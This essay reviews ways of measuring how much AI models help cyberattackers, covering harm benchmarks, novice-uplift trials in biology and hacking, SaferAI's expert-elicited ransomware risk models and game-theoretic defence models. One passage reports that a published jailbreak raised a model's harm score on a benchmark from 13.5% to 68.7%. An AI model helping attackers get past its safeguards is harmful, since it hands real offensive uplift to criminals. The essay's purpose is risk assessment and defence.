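Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a risk assessment has to consider how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage would follow, as well as measure the capability accurately. They expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

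Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing emails as an example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models could write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. They suggest that writing the email may never have been the difficult part. Recorded phishing fell sharply when a provider of free website addresses shut down, which suggests that access to infrastructure limited phishing more than writing emails did. But the number of complaints would not show whether scammers wrote better emails or spent less time writing the same number.

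Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied the framework to their own test, in which models complied with at least 90% of the questions and answered a third to a half correctly. But they rated the risk as only moderate, reasoning that an assistant speeds up known techniques, doesn't greatly reduce costs and still requires a user with technical knowledge.

The framework is a clear improvement on treating compliance as risk, but rating a factor "moderate" is a judgement rather than a measurement, so another expert could rate the same scores differently. These judgements can also go out of date quickly. The argument that users need technical knowledge was reasonable for chatbots in early 2025, but Claude Code's results on RAND's challenges have since undermined it.

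### Cheap, repeatable and early

The best argument for harm benchmarks is their speed. In 2024, one run of AgentHarm with GPT-4o took about ten minutes and cost $1 to $4 in model use. RAND's trial needed 157 people and was out of date by the time it was published. A developer can run a benchmark on every new version of a model, change one setting and run it again, which isn't possible with a trial that uses human participants.

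Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so testing many of them would serve as an early warning even if most never led to attacks. They accept that risk frameworks, including their own, miss things, but reply that researchers can't build defences against everything and need some way to choose.

Early warning is a good reason to keep running benchmarks, but they give better warning if they measure what a model can do separately from how often it refuses, because safeguards can fail. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple published method to get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, its harm score on AgentHarm rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. AgentHarm also has a harmless version of each task, and on those the model scored 82% when it didn't refuse. That 82% was a much better warning of what an attacker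 could get from the model than the original 13.5%.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this separation more thoroughly, reporting separately a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to pressure, how often it complies and how usable its harmful answers are. They tested 12 commercial models, mainly on chemical and biological questions, with a small hacking pilot on three of them. Models that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they did comply. A single harm score would hide this, and it matters most for open models, because users can remove their safeguards.

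Absolute scores are less trustworthy than rankings. On a 100-point scale, FUSE's automated judge rated harmful answers 18.4 points higher than human experts did, and its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.63. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to estimate how dangerous any one model is.

### What a test of prediction would need

To find out whether harm scores predict uplift, researchers would need many models, each with a harm score and a separately measured outcome. The outcome could be how many more novices complete an attack with that model than without AI. The researchers would rank the models on both measures and calculate the rank correlation

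*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*D*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are exactly reversed.

With ten models, the correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A benchmark could barely reach that value even if it typically misplaced models by two or three ranks. At that value, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 0.9. The models' scores would also have to differ clearly, and the strongest models' scores on Cybench no longer do.

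Trials with human participants would be expensive. Detecting an 18-point gain takes about 110 people in each group, so testing ten models against one shared control group would require about 1,200. Ranking the models reliably would take more people, because the differences between models are likely to be smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it.

Researchers could instead compare scores with the number of attacks in which criminals used each model. This would be cheaper, but criminals also choose models for their price and privacy. A model could appear in many attacks because it is free to run at home, even if another model would help each attacker more.

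The harm score should also predict uplift better than simpler measures, such as an ordinary programming test or the model's release date. Newer models tend to be better at most tasks, so a harm score might correlate with uplift only because both rise with general ability. If a simpler measure predicted uplift equally well, testing models on malicious requests would not improve the prediction.

No dataset of this kind seems to exist for hacking. The third version of CyberSecEval included Meta's trial with 62 employees, but that trial tested only Llama 3. The other three benchmarks and FUSE report no human outcomes. RAND gave its participants several models at once, so its trial produced one combined result rather than a result for each model.

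The existing comparisons are partial and too small to settle the question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's three models rank in exactly the opposite order on HarmBench compliance and on correct answers, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.448 between models' scores for malicious code and for ordinary programming, and called it moderate to almost strong. With the nine models in their table, a standard correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. In FUSE, the correlations among knowledge, resistance and the usability of harmful answers are 0.33 to 0.56, below the roughly 0.59 needed with 12 models. These measures are therefore poor substitutes for one another, and none of them measures uplift.

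### The gap in biology

Biologists have come closer to measuring the gap between computer tests and practical results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some novices had AI and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so model and user scores differed even on computer tasks.

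Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. They used models that had done well on biology benchmarks and switched off some of the safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

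So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The laboratory gain was probably above zero, but much smaller than the fourfold gain on a computer. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks.

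Part of this gap should not exist for hacking, because a coding agent can carry out most of an attack itself, whereas a chatbot can't handle cells or pipettes. But the laboratory novices also struggled to design DNA, which takes no manual skill. The models often gave them wrong sequences, and they requested the right materials no more often than the group without AI. Novice malware authors face the same problem when a model gives them faulty code, unless an agent can test it against a realistic copy of the target.

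## Risk models that turn scores into expected damage

Benchmark scores, exploit prices and trial results each describe one part of an attack. To estimate how much damage AI adds, researchers have to combine them with the number of attackers, how often they attack and what each success costs the victim. In December 2025, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI (Murray and colleagues) tried to model this for nine kinds of attack. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but their model shows which guesses an estimate of AI's effect depends on.

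### Harm as a product of four factors

For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage per success in dollars. The team splits *P* over the ATT&CK tactics that the attack can't do without and multiplies their chances of success.

The team starts from a baseline of the harm attackers would do with no AI or with AI too weak to help them. They built it from case studies and published figures from police, government agencies and security companies. An outside expert reviewed each model. In their worked example, a ransomware gang of about ten people, in RAND's OC3 tier, breaks into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a web application.

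| Tactic | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. With ten gangs, 200 attacks each and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the baseline is $102 million of damage a year. Ransom accounts for about $165,000 of the damage per success, because the team assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The other $650,000 is the victim's recovery cost, so an estimate that measured harm by criminals' earnings would miss about four fifths of the damage.

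To check whether the model was plausible, the team calculated what the gangs would earn. Each would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. Across all ransomware affiliates, that comes to roughly $600 million, while the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million of ransom payments in 2024. This gives some support to the product of the model's factors but not to each factor separately, since twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same total.

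Small errors also compound when a model multiplies nine probabilities. An expert who sets each one 5% too high (63% instead of 60%, for example) will overestimate *P* by 55%. *P* would be 0.1% if all nine were at the bottom of their ranges and 43% if all were at the top.

### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

The team then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They tied each factor to tasks from one of two benchmarks, Cybench, which has contest challenges, or BountyBench, which has real flaws. In the ransomware model, they used BountyBench for the chances of getting in, running code and gaining privileges, and for the number of gangs and attempts, and they used Cybench for the other factors.

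Some of these links are weak. The team used Cybench for extortion because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files, but concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Two of the nine scenarios rely on phishing, but neither benchmark tests social engineering.

The team also had to turn each AI's score into a single level of difficulty. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, mainly using language models. The best agent they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as one that could solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. The real agent had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones, so the experts were judging a hypothetical agent with quite different abilities.

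Nobody has data that link a benchmark score to a gang's success rate, so the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the link, and nine agreed. For each factor and each level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 judgements per round, so the team surveyed experts only on the small-company ransomware scenario.

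In discussion, experts gave reasons why technical skill might not be what limits attackers. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, since the group LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a group, though victims might not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. The experts also disagreed about how much AI would increase the number of attempted attacks. It could automate the slowest technical work, but a gang that attacked far more companies might attract the police.

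For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and asking each for estimates. One human expert then screened the estimates for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low.

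The team combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated these steps many times. The results form a distribution of possible annual harm instead of a single number.

### What the nine models show

The team compared the baseline with the best AI of late 2025 and with an imagined AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

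| Scenario | Expected harm with 2025 AI |
|---|---|
| OC1: phishing and invoice fraud | Rose the most |
| OC2: data theft with bought passwords | Rose |
| OC2: phishing for access to sell | Rose |
| OC3: flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rose |
| OC3: ransomware, small company | Rose |
| OC3: ransomware, large company | Fell |
| OC4: sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Rose |
| OC4: sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Rose |
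| OC5: espionage against a defence company | Fell |

Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team had included only scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The result therefore doesn't estimate the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

The two falls are partly a result of the method. The simulated experts thought that 2025 AI might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

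(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 5 to 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. If a simulated expert also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 8 to 12, the mean drops to 10 and expected harm falls by 43%, even though the most likely number hasn't changed.

AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because each tier had its own targets and methods, and the estimates for most tiers came from a language model. No single factor accounted for most of the increases, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The five tactics that most influenced the chance of success were Execution, Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation.

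The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI improved. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. The humans also expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

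Even the simulated experts' results vary widely. For small-company ransomware with 2025 AI, the most likely annual harm was about $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. The $102 million baseline is a simple product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI added nothing. With AI that solves every benchmark task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

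The top of the range was about 16 times the bottom for the number of gangs, about eight times for attempts per gang, and 34 times for the overall chance of success. The experts agreed more closely on the chance of passing each stage than on the number of gangs or attempts per gang, but the overall chance, which is the product of the stage chances, was more uncertain than either.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

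Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate what an attack costs the attacker instead of the damage it does. They reviewed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's incident data, and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two common ways of attacking websites. SaferAI used this list as a starting point for its own scenarios, so the two approaches aren't fully independent.

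Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to find the stages of an attack where AI would save attackers the most time and money. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and expenses that a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks without AI, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

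| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malware or other attack material) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Final actions, such as theft or destruction | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If a stage takes a share *w* of the cost and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the whole attack costs

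1 − *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

of what it did before. Making weaponisation ten times cheaper would cut the total by about 32%, while the same improvement in exploitation would cut it by only 9%. Even free weaponisation would leave 64% of the cost, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford at most 1.6 times as many attacks.

These shares come from some of the most damaging attacks in history, and an ordinary ransomware gang may spend its time differently. Single cases can also skew the averages. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. The experts estimated costs for a competent specialist, so the method applies poorly to a novice who could not do the work in any amount of time.

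*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the likelihood of each step over its cost, on the grounds that likelihood may apply to more kinds of risk. Likelihood is clearly the better measure for novices, since an agent may let them do something they couldn't do before. Cost is more informative for a state team that would succeed anyway and wants to attack more targets with the same staff.

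### An estimate for novices and experts

An invented example with two groups, novices and experts, shows how the factors combine. AI increases the number of novices by 50%, doubles the number of attempts each one makes, and raises their success rate from 2% to 3%. The number of experts stays the same, but each makes 30% more attempts, and their success rate rises from 50% to 55%.

| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
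|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per person | 10 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 50% | 55% |
| Expected successes | 200 | 900 | 500 | 715 |
| Damage per success | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $4.5 million | $250 million | $357.5 million |

The novices' expected successes rise by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5, and the experts' by 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. But the experts cause $107.5 million of extra damage and the novices only $3.5 million, because the experts were doing far more damage to begin with. In general,

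extra harm = baseline harm × (ratio − 1)

With these ratios, experts add more harm than novices whenever their baseline is more than about eight times the novices' (3.5/0.43). The result therefore depends more on the two baselines than on measuring uplift precisely.

The example holds the damage per success fixed, which may be wrong for novices. If agents let them attack larger companies and the average damage rose to $50,000, their total would rise 45-fold to $45 million. The extra harm from novices would still be smaller than that from experts unless the average reached about $125,000. SaferAI's models don't show how likely such a shift is. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the electricity scenarios, the number of attackers rose more for large suppliers, but the number of successful attacks rose more for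 small ones.

SaferAI's team divides the increase among the factors by taking the logarithm of each factor's ratio, which turns the multiplication into a sum. For the novices, extra attempts account for 46% of the increase (ln 2 / ln 4.5), and the additional people and the higher success rate account for 27% each. For the experts, attempts account for 73%.

### Which evidence informs which factor

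The nine models use only two benchmarks, but researchers could estimate each factor from evidence that measures it more directly.

| Factor | Useful evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Share of novices who can finish an attack in trials; counts of installed attack tools | Whether people who could attack would choose to |
| Attempts per attacker | Cost and time per attempt; attacks on decoy servers | Limits other than money and time, such as fear of arrest |
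| Chance of success | Trials, contests and simulated networks | Active defenders, in most tests |
| Damage per success | Surveys of victims' costs; sums stolen from smart contracts | Losses that victims don't report |

Broker prices can help with the first two rows, by showing which groups could not afford an exploit and how many a richer group could buy. They don't belong in the last row, because they reflect what buyers will pay for access rather than what victims lose.

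Using several kinds of evidence makes it easy to count one effect twice. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of tries, and a benchmark that allows five tries per target reports that it succeeds on 67% of targets. If a researcher enters 67% as *P* and also counts every try as an attempt, five tries appear to produce 3.4 successes, when the true average is one. The researcher should use either the rate per try with the number of tries, or the rate per target with the number of targets.

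A similar error arises when AI brings in new people who are less skilled than the existing ones. In the example, the 1,000 existing novices might reach a 4% success rate and the 500 newcomers only 1%, for an average of 3%. A trial that recruited only the existing kind of novice would measure a 4% rate. Multiplying that by the larger number of people and attempts gives a sixfold increase in successes instead of the correct 4.5-fold.

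Researchers could also count faster exploits twice. An agent that turns a patch into an exploit within a day gives its user more unpatched targets. Researchers can treat this as more attempts on vulnerable machines or as a higher chance of success per machine tried, but not both. The same mistake is possible with safeguards. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, and the team suggests adding a factor for the chance of getting past its safeguards. Anyone who uses a success rate from RAND's chatbot trial should leave that factor out, because the safeguards were on and refusals had already lowered the result.

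SaferAI's team avoids several such errors. The average ransom already reflects that only 30% of victims pay, so the team leaves that percentage out of *P*. Including it in both would cut the $102 million baseline to about $31 million. In some of its models, the team also assumes that reconnaissance always succeeds and accounts for its quality in later steps, for example in how convincing a phishing email is.

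Adding up scenarios can also count the same damage twice. If one criminal breaks into a company and sells the access to a ransomware gang, the damage could appear in the models of both. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models, so that the output of one becomes the input of the other.

### Expert guesses and perfect scores

The mapping from scores to harm still depends on the judgement of just nine volunteer experts, and some of their answers were odd. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they knew they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some adjusted their confidence sensibly and others hardly did.

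Murray and colleagues reply that nuclear engineers also use structured expert judgement where data are scarce, and that trials can't replace it entirely. Nobody can run a realistic trial with OC5 spies or with an AI that doesn't exist yet. They also argue that publishing numbers lets critics identify exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make the present numbers accurate.

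The nine risk models also have no level above an AI that can solve every benchmark task. Mythos Preview solved all of Cybench, so every factor tied to that benchmark has since been at its maximum. The risk models can't represent the difference between Mythos Preview and the OpenAI models that later broke into AISI's hardened network. To capture that difference, researchers would have to add harder tasks and ask experts for new estimates.

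### When defenders respond

SaferAI's models leave out new defences, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster. Game theory offers a way to include them. In Bono (2026), *The Adversarial Discount*, the chance of a breach is

*q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *e*)]

where *q*₀ is the chance without AI on either side, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack (1 means not at all) and *e* is the strength of the defender's AI. Attackers benefit from AI in two ways, because it raises *h* and also lowers *e* as they learn to evade the defences they meet.

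Suppose *q*₀ is 50% and AI doubles *h*. With no defensive AI, the chance of a breach rises to 67%, a gross uplift of 17 points. Suppose the defender then adds AI with a strength of 3, but the attacker adapts and halves that strength to 1.5. The chance falls to 44%, a net uplift of minus 6 points from the original 50%. If the defender's AI kept its full strength, the chance would be 33%. These values are invented, and a risk model would need real estimates of how quickly attackers' adaptation weakens defences.

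Bono's main result is about companies that must protect many systems. If an attack on one system fully informs detection on all the others, adding more systems gives the attacker no advantage. If the company learns nothing from one system about the rest and has to spread its defensive effort across them, each system's protection shrinks towards zero as it adds more. Bono also argues, without a formal proof, that companies will spend too much on private defences, which divert attackers to somebody else, and too little on sharing warnings. If so, *P* depends partly on cooperation between defenders, which tests of an attacker's AI can't measure.

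Defenders can also reduce damage without preventing attacks. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) modeled attacks on AI systems and found that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. In SaferAI's formula, this would lower *D* and leave *P* unchanged.

In the two-tier example, defenders would cancel the experts' gain by cutting the experts' success rate from 55% to about 38%, and the novices' gain by cutting theirs from 3% to about 0.7%.

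### Checking estimates against outcomes

SaferAI's team has not tested its estimates of AI's effect against later losses. When it published them in December 2025, that generation of AI had not been in use long enough to provide a year of losses. The team checked its work through expert reviews, compared human experts with simulated ones, and compared the baseline with known ransom payments. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models like these are hard to validate because there is little data on harm that researchers can link directly to AI. They argue that numerical estimates can at least be tested, since if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage that never appeared in loss figures, researchers would have a reason to review it.

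Smaller effects would be much harder to see. Chainalysis recorded a fall of about 36% in ransom payments in 2024. If AI had raised payments by a factor of 1.43 in a year when other causes cut them by 36%, the total would still have fallen by 8%.

Checking one factor at a time is more practical. For small-company ransomware, the simulated experts put the most likely chance of successful lateral movement at 70% with 2025 AI and 71% with AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the Chinese trial of experienced testers, a coding agent raised the share who reached an internal machine from 15% to 65%. The two measures differ, and gangs that already succeed two thirds of the time have less room to improve. But the trial is a reason to suspect that the simulated experts underestimated how much agents help with this stage.

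Researchers could also publish ranges in advance for things they can count, such as active ransomware gangs or attacks per gang, and check how often the outcomes fall inside them. About nine in ten outcomes should fall within a 90% range. The ranges would also have to be narrow enough to be useful. A forecast of between $9 million and $1.75 billion would be too wide, because the outcome in almost any year would fall inside it.
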